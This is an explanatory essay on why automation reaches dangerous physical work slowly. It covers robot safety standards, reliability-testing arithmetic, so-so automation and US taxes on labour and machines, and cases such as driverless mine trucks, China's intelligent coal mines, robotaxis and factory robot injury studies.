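A machine that works near people must be shown to be safe. For industrial robots, most of the rules are in ISO 10218, an international standard whose first part covers the robot and whose second part covers the installation. The 2025 revision of the second part includes the earlier force and pressure limits for contact between robots and people, according to the website Humanoid Liability. It also refers to "collaborative applications" instead of "collaborative robots". The change in wording matters because an arm that is harmless holding a sponge can kill someone if it holds a nail gun. An employer therefore can't rely on the robot's certificate alone and has to assess the whole installation. That assessment may soon be out of date on a site that changes every day.

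The British standards body BSI points out that ISO 10218 doesn't deal with the risks of a robot that moves around. Cutting the power to a factory arm usually makes it safer, but a legged robot such as a humanoid can fall on someone when it loses power. IEEE (2025), the engineers' association, notes that most existing standards assume a robot is fixed in place or stable when it stands still.

ISO is preparing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to balance. It is at the committee draft stage, and Humanoid Liability estimates publication in 2027. European work on adopting the text began in January 2026, according to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *prSRPS EN ISO 25785-1:2026* (2026) links it to the EU's Machinery Regulation. The standard could eventually make approval easier,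 because EU authorities presume that a machine built to an officially listed standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

The draft will help least in some of the most dangerous places. It applies to workplaces that keep the public out, and it doesn't cover the hazards of extreme climates, vertical surfaces, underground work, explosive dust or gas, nuclear sites, or loads such as molten metal. A company selling a humanoid robot to a mine would have to show in some other way that the robot is safe there. The draft also excludes robots that an operator steers entirely by remote control.

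Without a recognised standard, a manufacturer will find it harder to persuade a court or an insurer that it took reasonable care. After an accident, the manufacturer, the firm that installed the robot and the contractor may each blame the others. Since injured American workers can usually sue the manufacturer but not their employer, the manufacturer has to include the cost of insurance and lawsuits in the robot's price. A company that sells only a few hundred machines has to spread the cost of a large claim over those few sales.

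### Wrong answers and falling loads

The clerk in the office example can correct most mistakes before anyone acts on them. But a 30-kilogram bundle of shingles that slips off a roof six metres up hits the ground in 1.1 seconds, at about 39 kilometres an hour, which leaves no time to correct the mistake.

In the office case, one task in 50 contained a missed error, yet these errors cost an average of only $4 per task. Suppose one falling bundle in 100 kills somebody. At the official value of $13.7 million per life, each fall would cost an average of $137,000. To keep the average cost at $4 per lift, the robot could drop no more than about one bundle in 34,000. The employer would bear only part of that cost, but a regulator or insurer might insist on a similar level of safety.

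Proving such reliability is expensive. If a robot makes n lifts without a drop, a tester can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below one in 34,000 therefore takes roughly 100,000 lifts in a row without a drop. At ten lifts an hour and 1,500 hours a year, one robot would need almost seven years. Ten robots on a test site could finish in about eight months, but a major change to the software might require starting again. The contractor can avoid much of this testing by fencing off the ground below the roof. A dropped load is then less likely to hurt anyone, but the fencing takes up space and time on each new site.

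Some digital errors are just as dangerous. A wrong dose in an electronic prescription can kill a patient, a missed tumour on a scan can delay treatment until it is too late, and a fault in control software can cause an explosion at a chemical plant. One faulty program can also repeat its mistake in thousands of hospitals. Employers in these fields also have to pay for extensive testing and expert review, so automation there costs more than the price of computing suggests. A doctor can check a prescription before the patient takes the drug, but when software controls a chemical plant in real time, nobody can check each command before it takes effect. Its developers therefore have to prove it safe to much the same standard as the maker of a roofing robot.

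## So-so automation and the tax treatment of machines

An employer has a reason to install any machine that saves money, even one that saves only 1%. A machine that saves 1% may replace as many workers as one that saves 50%, but it adds almost nothing to what the economy can produce. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this a "so-so" technology. Small savings on easy digital tasks could help explain why so little AI money reaches dangerous work. American tax law may add to the problem, because it taxes wages much more heavily than machines.

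### Displacement and productivity

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, describe production as a range of tasks that either people or machines (including software) can do. As in their study of ageing countries, a firm automates a task if

c_M < c_W

where c_M is the cost of doing the task with a machine and c_W is the cost with a worker. If a call-centre worker costs $40 an hour and handles ten calls, each call costs $4. A system that costs $19 an hour and handles five calls does the job for $3.80, so the firm switches to save 5%.

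Automation changes the demand for labour in two ways. Machines take over tasks that people did, so wages make up a smaller share of the value of output. This is the displacement effect. Automation also makes production cheaper, so output expands and firms need more people for the tasks that machines can't do. This productivity effect is larger when automation cuts costs more.

In the simplest version of the model, each task keeps a fixed share of total spending. If firms automate a small share n of all tasks, the total wage bill changes by about

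n × [ln(c_W/c_M) − 1/s]

where s is labour's share of output and ln is the natural logarithm. The first term in the brackets is the productivity effect and the second is the displacement effect, which is the same however good the machine is. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), workers received 52.7% of American business output in the third quarter of 2026. With that share, automating 1% of tasks lowers the wage bill by 1.90% through displacement. A 5% saving adds back 0.05% and a 40% saving adds back 0.51%. To raise the wage bill, a machine would have to cut the cost of the task by about 85%.

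That threshold is so high because the calculation holds the number of machines fixed. Investment normally adds machines, which raises the demand for labour in the model. New kinds of work also raise it. Labour's share of American farm output fell from 33% to 17% between about 1850 and 1870, as reapers and harvesters spread. Total demand for labour still rose, because growing industry created new jobs in factories and offices.

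Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that between 1947 and 1987, displacement lowered American labour demand by 0.48% a year and new tasks raised it by 0.47%. From 1987 to 2017, displacement rose to 0.70% a year while the contribution of new tasks fell to 0.35%. Growth in output per person slowed from 2.4% to 1.54% a year. We would expect faster automation with slower growth if many of the machines were so-so. But the estimates come from changes in labour's share of output, which can also fall if companies gain more power over prices or wages.

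### Why the smaller saving may come first

In a hypothetical example, two groups of 10,000 workers each cost employers $1 billion a year. One group answers calls, and the other does a job as deadly as roofing. Software would cut the cost of the calls by 5%, while a machine would cut the cost of the dangerous job by 40%.

At the roofers' death rate, about five of the 10,000 die each year. Preventing those deaths, valued at the official value of a statistical life, and 300 injuries, valued at $40,000 each, would be worth about $80 million a year. Suppose employers would save a quarter of that through lower insurance premiums and danger pay, and an inventor can charge half of what employers save. The costs and chances of success in the table are also assumptions. The totals cover ten years and ignore interest.

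| | Call-centre system | Machine for the dangerous job |
|---|---|---|
| Employers' saving per year | $50 million | $420 million |
| Further value of safety to workers per year | None | $60 million |
| Inventor's income per year | $25 million | $210 million |
| Development cost | $20 million | $500 million |
| Chance of success | 90% | 20% |
| Inventor's expected profit | $205 million | −$80 million |
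| Expected gain to everyone | $430 million | $460 million |

An investor would fund the call-centre system and turn down the machine, even though the machine has the larger expected benefit and would be worth almost ten times as much a year if it worked. The machine's expected benefit is larger because of safety, without which it would be only $300 million. A modest technical advance that raised the chance of success from 20% to 25% could change the investor's decision, because the inventor could then expect a profit of $25 million.

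Investors can fund both the call-centre system and the machine if both are profitable. The two projects compete only where they need the same scarce engineers or computing power.

The bottom row also assumes that the replaced workers find equally productive jobs. If one in 20 of the call-centre workers never worked again, the lost output would cancel the $50 million saving. The machine's saving would be cancelled only if more than two in five of the workers it replaced never worked again. This is why economists worry more about so-so automation than about brilliant automation.

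### So-so machines can be physical

Automation is "so-so" when it saves little, whether the technology is physical or digital. Acemoglu and Restrepo's own example, automated customer service, is digital. The Tax Foundation, an American think tank, uses a physical example, supermarket self-checkouts, to explain the idea in *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers*. Self-checkouts take over some of the cashier's work without making the remaining cashiers more productive, and the customer now does the scanning. The Tax Foundation objects that the argument leaves out whatever useful work the cashiers do next.

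Industrial robots are harder to classify. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *The Wrong Kind of AI?*, report that employment and wages grew significantly less in American areas more exposed to robots, such as Detroit, although industry-level data suggest that robots raised productivity. The effects seem to have been better in Germany, Japan and South Korea, where ageing has made production workers scarce, so replacing them with machines saves more.

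Acemoglu and Restrepo expected much of AI to be so-so because it was moving into tasks that people already do well. Their examples are recognising images and speech, which are digital, and hand-eye coordination, which is physical. The first roofing robots could easily be so-so too. A robot that only just breaks even saves its owner no money, so it would add little to measured output. It could still be well worth having if it kept people off the roof, because most of the value of that safety doesn't appear in the contractor's accounts.

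### Measured gains from AI

Many of the measured gains from AI at work are larger than "so-so" would suggest. The table lists results Stanford HAI collected from studies of individual workers and teams. The last column, calculated from the gains, shows how much less labour each unit of output needs, before counting the cost of the AI.

| Work | What increased | Gain | Fall in labour per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
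| Customer support | Problems solved per hour | 14–15% | 12–13% |
| Software | Completed code changes | 26% | 21% |
| Marketing | Advertising output per worker | 50% | 33% |
| Accounting | Clients supported per week | 55% | 35% |

Acemoglu and Restrepo chose customer support as their example of so-so automation, but they had in mind systems that replace the agent. In the customer-support study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, an AI assistant made suggestions to human agents, and the least experienced became 30% to 35% more productive. The two are compatible because a tool can be very useful to an agent and still do the job poorly on its own.

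More output doesn't always mean more value. A programmer who completes 26% more code changes may be making smaller ones, and an extra advertisement is worth little if nobody clicks on it.

Some studies found no gain. METR, the organisation that assessed Anthropic's research speed, found that experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with AI tools available, although they thought the tools were helping. When METR tried to repeat the study, it had trouble finding developers willing to work without AI, but it concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up by late 2025. In another experiment, software engineers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar code library were no faster on average, and those who relied on it heavily learned less.

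Agents have since become able to do whole tasks, so replacement is now a more realistic test. The agent in the earlier example of a clerk updating customer records cut the cost per task from $40 to $25, or by 38%, not counting the expense of connecting it to the company's systems. That is close to the saving from the dangerous-job machine above. The same office would lose money with a less reliable agent, so whether an agent counts as so-so automation depends on the task and the model.

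### A forecast of small gains

Acemoglu forecast in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and equipment, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. The figure is unchanged in the published version of *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). It rests on a simple approximation:

gain in productivity ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving

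The forecast weights tasks by their share of the economy's output. If AI affected 5% of them and cut their cost by 13%, as in customer support, the gain would be 0.65%, almost exactly Acemoglu's forecast of 0.66%. If it affected 15% and cut their cost by 30%, the gain would be 4.5%. Acemoglu thought even 0.66% might be too high, because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

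Some later evidence supports a small estimate. Stanford HAI cites a survey of 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, who reported widespread use of AI but little effect on productivity so far. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated that AI added 0.01 percentage points to total factor productivity in 2025.

Other estimates are much higher. The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. A study of 12,000 European firms found that adopting AI raised output per worker by 4% without reducing employment in the short run. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis used workers' reports of time saved to calculate that generative AI had already raised American labour productivity by 1.1% to 1.3%, though workers can misjudge those savings, as METR's developers did. The Organisation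 for Economic Co-operation and Development projects that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and Britain over a decade.

Some of these figures aren't directly comparable with Acemoglu's, because labour productivity (output per hour) also rises when companies buy more equipment. But the forecast is probably too low, because that difference can't explain the whole gap and the forecast's inputs are based on weaker systems than companies can buy now.

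National statistics can't yet settle the question. American labour productivity rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, but quarterly figures vary widely. Over the full year it rose by 2.4%, barely above the average of 2.2% since 1947. An earlier estimate for the year, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was 2.1%. That ordinary revision of 0.3 percentage points is more than four times the effect Acemoglu forecast, which was less than 0.07 points a year.

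There are signs of displacement too. Labour's 52.7% share of output is the lowest since the series began in 1947, and real hourly pay rose by only 0.7% over the year. By September 2025, employment among American software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen almost 20% from its 2022 peak. But between 2022 and early 2025, unemployment rose by 0.94 percentage points among the workers least exposed to AI and by 0.30 points among the most exposed, so AI can't explain all the changes in the job market.

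Productivity has grown little in manufacturing, the sector with the most robots, even as it has risen elsewhere. Manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026 and has grown by only 0.3% a year since the end of 2019.

### How the United States taxes workers and machines

Taxes can make so-so automation worth more to an employer than to the economy. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimate an effective tax of 25.5% on labour. This is the gap between what an employer pays and what the job is worth to the worker, as a share of the employer's cost. Most of it is payroll tax, at 15.3% of wages, and income tax, at about 10% for most earners. The rest arises because workers value a dollar of benefits such as health insurance at only about 65 cents. Counting the welfare payments people lose when they take a job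 raises the rate to 33.5%.

The effective tax rate on a machine is the share of its return, after wear and tear, that its investors lose to tax. If the machine earns 5% and they keep 4.5%, the rate is 10%. The rate for both equipment and software was about 20% in 2000, about 10% in the 2010s and about 5% after the 2017 tax reform.

The difference is even larger than these percentages suggest, because the tax on a machine applies only to its return. Suppose a $100,000 machine loses $15,000 of its value each year and its investors want $5,000 after tax. At a rate of 10%, the machine has to earn $20,556 a year. Tax is $556 of that, or under 3%, compared with a quarter of the cost of a worker. But the machine's price also includes the tax on the wages of the people who built it, which narrows the gap.

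About half of the fall in the rates on equipment and software since 2000 came from more generous depreciation rules. A company usually has to deduct the cost of a machine from its taxable profit over several years. If it can deduct everything at once, it gets the tax benefit sooner. For a corporation that pays with its shareholders' money, the amount a machine must earn each year per dollar of its price is

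(r + δ) × (1 − ατ)/(1 − τ)

where r is the return shareholders want, δ is the yearly loss of value, τ is the corporate tax rate and α is the present value of the deductions per dollar spent. With an immediate deduction, α is 1 and the corporate tax cancels out. If the company instead has to spread the deductions evenly over five years, α is about 0.87 at 5% interest. At the federal tax rate of 21%, the machine then has to earn about 3.6% more. Borrowing can turn the tax into a small subsidy, because the company also deducts the interest.

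Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that American companies automate too much. They calculate that if the government could freely set tax rates on labour and capital, the best rates would be 18.2% on labour and 26.7% on capital. This would raise employment by about 4% and welfare by the equivalent of a 0.38% rise in consumption. If the existing rates had to stay, they would recommend adding a tax of about 10% on machines used in tasks where people have the advantage. Firms would then automate one of those tasks only if doing so cut its cost by more than about 10%.

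That rule would stop the 5% call-centre system and allow the 40% machine, but it doesn't account for injuries. The full premium for a roofer's risk of death is $6,672 a year, or about 7% of what a full-time roofer costs an employer. A machine that saved 5% in other costs and prevented those deaths would be worth about 12% in total, yet the tax would stop a contractor from buying it unless the contractor bore most of the cost of the danger.

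The case for taxing machines more is disputed. ITIF (2020), a technology-policy think tank in Washington, argued that a related report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compared the taxes on labour and machinery wrongly, and that higher taxes on machinery would slow wage growth. The case also depends on how much people would cut their saving if the government taxed capital more. Acemoglu and colleagues assume a moderate response, while many theoretical models assume a very strong one, which favours low taxes on capital.

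They also cite evidence that seems to contradict their argument. Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato found that American counties that benefited more from faster depreciation had 3.3% higher investment and 2% higher employment than counties that benefited less, with no difference in wages. The tax break may have done more to help companies expand with the kinds of machines they already used, which creates jobs, than to lead them to replace people. If so, a general tax on equipment could reduce employment, and the narrower tax on automation would be safer. But a tax office would have to decide which machines replace people, and companies would have an incentive to dispute its decisions.

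### The 2025 tax law

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which President Trump signed on 4 July 2025, made machines cheaper again. The first-year deduction for equipment had fallen to 40% of the price, and the law permanently raised it to 100% for property that a company acquires after 19 January 2025, according to the accounting firm EY (2025). Companies can also deduct more of the interest they pay, Maureen Leddy reported for Checkpoint News. The estimate of a 5% tax on equipment and software after 2017 assumed a full first-year deduction, so the rate is probably close to 5% now.

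The law also lets companies deduct the cost of domestic research immediately, rather than over several years as they had been required to since 2022. They can deduct what remained from earlier years over one or two years, according to Morgan Lewis' *New Section 174A Restores Domestic R&E Deductibility* (2025). Research abroad still takes 15 years to deduct, according to Frazier & Deeter's *Big Changes for R&D Tax Breaks*. At 5% interest and a 21% tax rate, a profitable company that spends $100 million on research saves $21 million in tax if it does the work in the United States and the equivalent of about $14.5 million if it does the work abroad.

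### Software against robots

None of this clearly favours software over robots. Acemoglu and colleagues find almost the same effective tax on both. The research deduction gives software companies and companies that design robots the same tax saving on each dollar of research, though it may be worth more to software companies relative to their sales, because research makes up more of their costs.

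One provision even favours physical products. Until 2030, companies can immediately deduct the cost of certain buildings they use for manufacturing, according to ThinkAdvisor's *OBBB Restores 100% First-Year Bonus Depreciation* (2025). A robot factory could qualify, but a data centre probably couldn't because it makes no physical product.

Small firms may not get the full benefit of these tax rules. A roofing contractor with $50,000 of taxable profit can't make full use of a $200,000 deduction in the year it buys a robot. An office that pays for AI by the month avoids this problem because it deducts each bill as an ordinary expense. This advantage comes from how sellers charge for software, so a company that rented out roofing robots could offer it too.

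Even a contractor who can use the whole deduction saves little compared with the other costs of a robot. The roofing robot in the earlier example lost its owner $36,200 a year at 1,500 hours of work. Deducting the price at once instead of over five years would save about $1,600 a year.

The tax on labour matters more, and it gives employers a reason to replace office workers and roofers alike. It may be slightly heavier, relative to pay, for manual jobs, because most of the payroll tax doesn't apply to pay above a cap ($132,900 in 2019). Well-paid programmers earn more than the cap, but few roofers do. However, a contractor who hires roofers off the books pays no payroll tax on them, so the tax gives the contractor no reason to buy a machine.

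## Dangerous work that has been automated

A roofing robot would lose money at the costs estimated above, but mining companies already run thousands of driverless trucks. Factories, armies and nuclear operators have also given dangerous tasks to machines. If the explanations so far are right, each of these cases should lack at least one of the obstacles that keep robots off roofs.

### Driverless trucks in mines

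A driverless haul truck carries ore or waste rock from an excavator to a crusher or a dump. Staff draw the mine's roads in a control system, which reserves a stretch of road for each truck. The truck uses satellite positioning to follow its route and brakes if its sensors detect an obstacle. Other vehicles on site broadcast their positions, and a screen in each one shows where the trucks are about to go. A person still operates the excavator.

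The first commercial fleets started work in Chile and Australia in 2008, according to *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023), a report for the US government's workplace safety institute. The table shows recent counts by GlobalData, a market research company. The latest count is from its *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026), and the trade website Mining Technology published the earlier ones.

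| Driverless haul trucks | July 2024 | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 562 | 2,090 | 3,843 |
| Rest of the world | 1,518 | 1,742 | 1,841 |
| Total | 2,080 | 3,832 | 5,684 |

In 2025 the industry was forecast to have close to 5,000 trucks by the end of 2030, and it passed that number within a year. China accounts for 95% of the growth since July 2025. The latest count includes trucks that are ready for automation but may still have drivers, so the number of driverless trucks is smaller.

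Mining companies paid for these trucks, and they use each one heavily. If a truck runs 7,000 hours a year, almost five times the 1,500 hours a roofing crew might get from a robot, it needs four drivers working 1,750 hours each. Supervision is also cheap. According to Pitts, the Chinese supplier CiDi reports about one supervisor per 100 trucks at some sites, though the ratio depends on the mine's layout and how often trucks need help.

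On the same assumptions, all 5,684 trucks would do the work of about 23,000 drivers, half the number of loggers in the United States. Logging's small workforce therefore doesn't fully explain why it has no equivalent. A mining company can order hundreds of trucks at once (BHP had 360 in 2025 and Rio Tinto 305), while most logging companies are small.

Wages are only part of the saving. Haight and Burgess-Limerick visited ten mines in four countries, where companies generally reported no redundancies. The gains came largely from keeping machines running. For example, underground loaders without a driver on board can work through blasting and shift changes, and by one estimate they are about 24% more productive.

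Mines with driverless trucks report much better safety figures, but automation may not account for all of the difference. BHP's Jimblebar mine in Western Australia brought in driverless trucks between the 2014 and 2018 financial years, and truck incidents there fell from 590 to 51 per million hours. Rio Tinto reports 0.27 near-collisions per million truck hours at its driverless sites and 2.76 at the others. Jimblebar may have changed more than its trucks in those years, and most of Rio Tinto's driverless sites are in Australia, so they may differ from the rest in other ways.

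A comparison of driverless and manually driven trucks at one mine in Western Australia shows a much smaller difference. Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022), in *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*, analysed 998 incidents there. Up to the 2018 financial year, driverless trucks averaged 866 incidents per million hours and manually driven ones 968. They concluded that automation had changed the kind of risk at the mine more than it had removed risk.

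The main benefit of driverless trucks is that there is no driver to hurt, which incident counts don't measure. In January 2018, lightning struck a driverless truck, and an exploding tyre damaged its empty cab.

The remaining danger is mostly to people who work near the trucks. Western Australia's regulator published summaries of 53 incidents with driverless trucks between January 2010 and May 2021. In 18 of them, a vehicle driven by a person got in a truck's way, and seven of those 18 ended in a collision. In another ten, a truck slid on a wet road. The trucks couldn't recognise a wet surface, so staff had to set a lower speed limit for them.

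Some of the most dangerous mining tasks still need people. As of 2023, nobody had automated the bolting that holds up the roof of a new tunnel in a coal mine. Automation can also fail on a closed site. One underground mine abandoned automated loaders because they stopped at the tight turns off its spiral ramp. Human drivers had forced the machines round these turns, sometimes hitting the rock.

### China's programme for dangerous posts

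Government policy probably explains much of China's lead in driverless trucks. A national guideline in 2020 called for "intelligent" coal mines, and the follow-up guide, *煤矿智能化建设指南（2021年版）* (2021), set out designs for underground mines, open-pit mines and coal-washing plants.

The pressure increased after an open-pit mine in Inner Mongolia collapsed in February 2023, killing 53 people. It was the worst open-pit coal mine accident since the People's Republic was founded, according to the Huainan government's *《关于防范遏制矿山领域重特大生产安全事故的硬措施》解读*, an official explanation of the safety measures that followed. High coal prices had encouraged mines to produce more than they safely could.

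In April 2024 seven agencies issued a joint order, the National Mine Safety Administration's *关于深入推进矿山智能化建设 促进矿山安全发展的指导意见* (2024). It sets these targets for 2026:

- Smart equipment or robots should replace people in at least 30% of dangerous and heavy posts in coal mines, with a lower target for other mines.
- Intelligent mines should account for at least 60% of coal capacity.
- At least 30% of working faces, where miners cut the coal, should be intelligent.
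- At least 80% of those intelligent faces should be in regular operation.

The first target is unusual because it applies to dangerous posts whether or not replacing the workers saves money. A mine manager who has to meet it will look for machines that the market alone might never have produced. *Overview of development and research on intelligent mining robots in China* (Yang, Dai and Bao, 2026) reports that demand from the programme has driven research on mining robots.

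Provinces turn the national targets into lists of mines. The Guizhou government's *加快贵州省煤矿智能化建设实施方案（2024-2026）*, for example, calls for full conversion work at 75 mines, with at least 50 finished by the end of 2025, and upgrades to supporting systems at another 260. The plan makes companies responsible for the work, with government guidance and support, so mine owners pay much of the cost. Some of the largest owners, such as CHN Energy, are state-owned.

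A separate rule from 2022 requires mines to set aside money for safety on every tonne of coal, from 5 yuan at open-pit mines to 50 yuan at underground mines prone to gas outbursts or rock bursts. An outburst-prone mine that digs five million tonnes a year has to reserve 250 million yuan. The owner can't keep that money as profit, so using it to buy safety equipment reduces profit by less than the equipment's price.

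The 2024 order covers only mines. Chemical plants came under a national campaign, launched in 2015, to replace people with machinery in high-risk industries and cut the number of workers at high-risk sites by 30% within three years. Chemical plants are easier to automate than mines in one respect, because liquids and gases flow through pipes. Operators can use sensors and valves to run much of the process from a control room, without a robot that has to walk or grip.

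China reached its capacity target early. By the end of 2025, it had 1,066 intelligent coal mines with over 65% of national capacity, according to National Energy Administration figures in GMT8 Press' *Good news came from the intelligent construction of coal mines* (2026). The agency says the programme has reduced labour and improved safety. Shanxi, which mined nearly 30% of China's coal between 2021 and 2025, was still speeding up its conversions in January 2026, partly to keep winter supply stable, according to Zhu and Zhou's *Shanxi speeds up smart coal mines* (2026).

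These figures give little indication of how many people have left dangerous posts. A mine can count as intelligent while people still do much of the work underground. Sxcoal's *China's coal mining smart transformation still in early stage; further development needed* describes the first demonstration mines as still at an early or intermediate level of automation. The Chinese review *煤矿智能化建设中的共性难题与技术升级路径*, on common problems in the programme, describes a "mid-level bottleneck". It reports that direct financial returns look poor relative to the investment and that mines struggle to keep the systems in regular use. A target for regular operation suggests that officials were also worried about how regularly the systems were used.

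The safety claim is even harder to check. Mines have a reason to hide accidents, and after the disasters of 2023, three years into the programme, China's leaders ordered investigators to pursue concealed and false reports. Even accurate death rates for intelligent mines would be hard to interpret, because large modern mines were probably safer than other mines before they installed intelligent systems.

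China's programme is good evidence that a government can get companies to buy machines for dangerous work, but the evidence that fewer miners die as a result is much weaker.

### Taxis and freight trucks

Driverless taxis have the best safety record of any large group of robots outside a closed site. Investors gave Waymo $16 billion in February, and by June 2026 its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo provided more than 1.5 million rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day, according to state data (Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

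Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers. The human rates come from police crash records and mileage data for ordinary passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo then adjusts these rates to reflect where in each city its taxis drive most.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
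| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% less common. Rear-end collisions showed the smallest reduction, with 48% fewer injury crashes.

This is Waymo's own analysis, but outsiders can repeat it because it relies on crash reports that companies must file with the federal government. Police never hear about some human crashes, so Waymo raises the human rate for "any reported injury", using a national estimate that may not fit each city. It doesn't correct the other two rows, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are. But the human average includes drunk drivers and teenagers, and a professional taxi driver might do better.

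Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. If the same is true everywhere it operates, its rate of injury crashes per mile with a passenger is about 1.3 per million, still about a third of the human rate. Waymo hasn't yet driven far enough for the data to show much about deaths. Americans have a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had only about three over Waymo's total distance.

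Freight trucks are far behind. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) reports that Aurora, a leading developer, had driven 440,000 miles by June 2026. Even if nobody died in those miles, the statistical rule used earlier for dropped shingles could show only that Aurora's trucks have fewer than one fatal crash per 147,000 miles. Trucks with human drivers have one or two per 100 million miles.

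Investors are paying for Aurora's driverless trucks. The company lost $270 million in the second quarter on revenue of $2 million, according to CFi.CN's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026). It plans to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026, earning about $80 million a year at a little over $2 a mile. That is almost 200,000 miles a year per truck, roughly twice what one long-haul driver covers. As in mining, the business depends on running each machine for longer than a person could.

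The trucking company Hirschbach has signed a memorandum of understanding to put 500 of Aurora's driverless trucks on the road in 2027 and 2028. Aurora's manufacturing partner aims to reach a production rate of 1,000 trucks a year by the end of 2026 (FleetOwner, *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight*, 2026). Volvo and its partners have started a freight service in Texas (FleetOwner, *Autonomous notes*, 2026). In August, California issued its first permits to test self-driving trucks to Aurora and Kodiak, days after the Teamsters union sued to overturn the rules that allow them (Popa, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, 2026).

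Self-driving taxis and trucks avoid the worst problems of robot hardware. A vehicle already has an engine and a power supply, and the software only has to steer, accelerate and brake. Human driving also provides video paired with the driver's control inputs, a kind of data that most robots lack.

Driverless taxis came before driverless trucks even though truck drivers far outnumber taxi drivers, so market size is a poor predictor of which driving jobs are automated first. However, Waymo may also be aiming for private car journeys, which would make its market much larger. Driverless taxis are also easier to engineer, because a taxi in a city can usually slow down and pull over when it needs help, while a loaded truck at 65 miles an hour takes about 160 metres to stop.

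### Factory robots and injuries

Robots have replaced physical work on the largest scale in factories. Employers installed 542,000 industrial robots worldwide in 2024, more than twice as many as a decade earlier, and China had over two million in operation (China Daily (2025)). American installations recovered in 2025, rising 11% to 38,000, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026). Carmakers took 13,500 of them. The International Federation of Robotics estimates that China installed about ten times as many robots as the United States, or roughly 380,000, up from 295,000 in 2024. China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 puts robotics at the centre of its industrial policy (International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026)).

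Factory robots weld, paint and carry parts, often behind a fence, and repeat the same motion all day. Manufacturers bought most of them to save labour or improve quality, but the robots also took over work that injures people.

Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial Robots, Workers’ Safety, and Health*, measured the effect on injuries. They used US government records from 2005 to 2011, with about 446,000 yearly reports from individual workplaces, mostly in high-hazard industries. Nobody records how many robots each American town has, so they estimated each area's exposure as

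exposure = Σ (share of the area's jobs in an industry) × (robots per 1,000 workers in that industry)

where the sum runs over all industries and the job shares date from 1990. Suppose a tenth of an area's jobs are in manufacturing, with 13 robots per 1,000 workers, and the rest are in industries with 0.2. The area's exposure is then 1.3 + 0.18, or about 1.5 robots per 1,000 workers.

Local conditions could affect both robot adoption and injuries. For example, a struggling factory might spend less on both machines and safety. Gihleb and colleagues therefore predicted American exposure to robots from robot adoption in the same industries in nine European countries, which an American town can't influence. They also checked that injury trends in the late 1990s weren't correlated with later robot adoption.

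"Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health" found that 1.34 more robots per 1,000 workers reduced injuries by about 1.2 per 100 full-time workers a year, or 16%. In manufacturing, they fell by 1.75 per 100, or 28%. These are rates among people still employed, so the declines don't simply reflect a smaller workforce.

Gihleb and colleagues found no significant effect of robots on injuries serious enough to keep people off work, possibly because employers report those less reliably. They also found no significant effect in construction or agriculture. The estimate for construction was a fall of 1.2 injuries with a standard error of 10.3, which is consistent with either a large rise or a large fall. Building sites had too few robots for the study to estimate their effect precisely.

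In American areas, an increase in robots was also associated with a 10.5% rise in deaths from drugs and alcohol and more days of poor mental health. Gihleb and colleagues suspect that fear of losing work is the reason. In Germany, where they followed the same people over time, a similar increase in exposure to robots reduced disability by 5% and physically demanding work by 4%, without harming mental health. German factory workers had less reason to fear for their jobs, since robots didn't cause large job losses there. In an article on the research website VoxDev, Luo and colleagues (2025) link industrial robots to safer workplaces in Chinese cities.

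Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran compared yearly injury records from 141 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020. Warehouses with robots had 40% fewer severe injuries (those that made someone miss work) but 77% more minor ones, such as sprains and strains, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025). Minor injuries rose most in busy periods such as Prime Day.

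The researchers also read thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. The robots had taken over much of the heavy lifting and long walks, and workers described the job as less exhausting. But some had to pick items two to three times as fast as workers at older sites, repeating the same few movements.

By contrast, a union-backed report found 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's robotic sites in 2019, over 54% more than at its other sites, according to the labour law blog OnLabor. Much of the contradiction probably comes from how each study defines a serious injury. The union report includes injuries that put a worker on light duty, while Burtch and colleagues count those as minor. Both results could be true if robotic warehouses have fewer broken bones but more strained shoulders.

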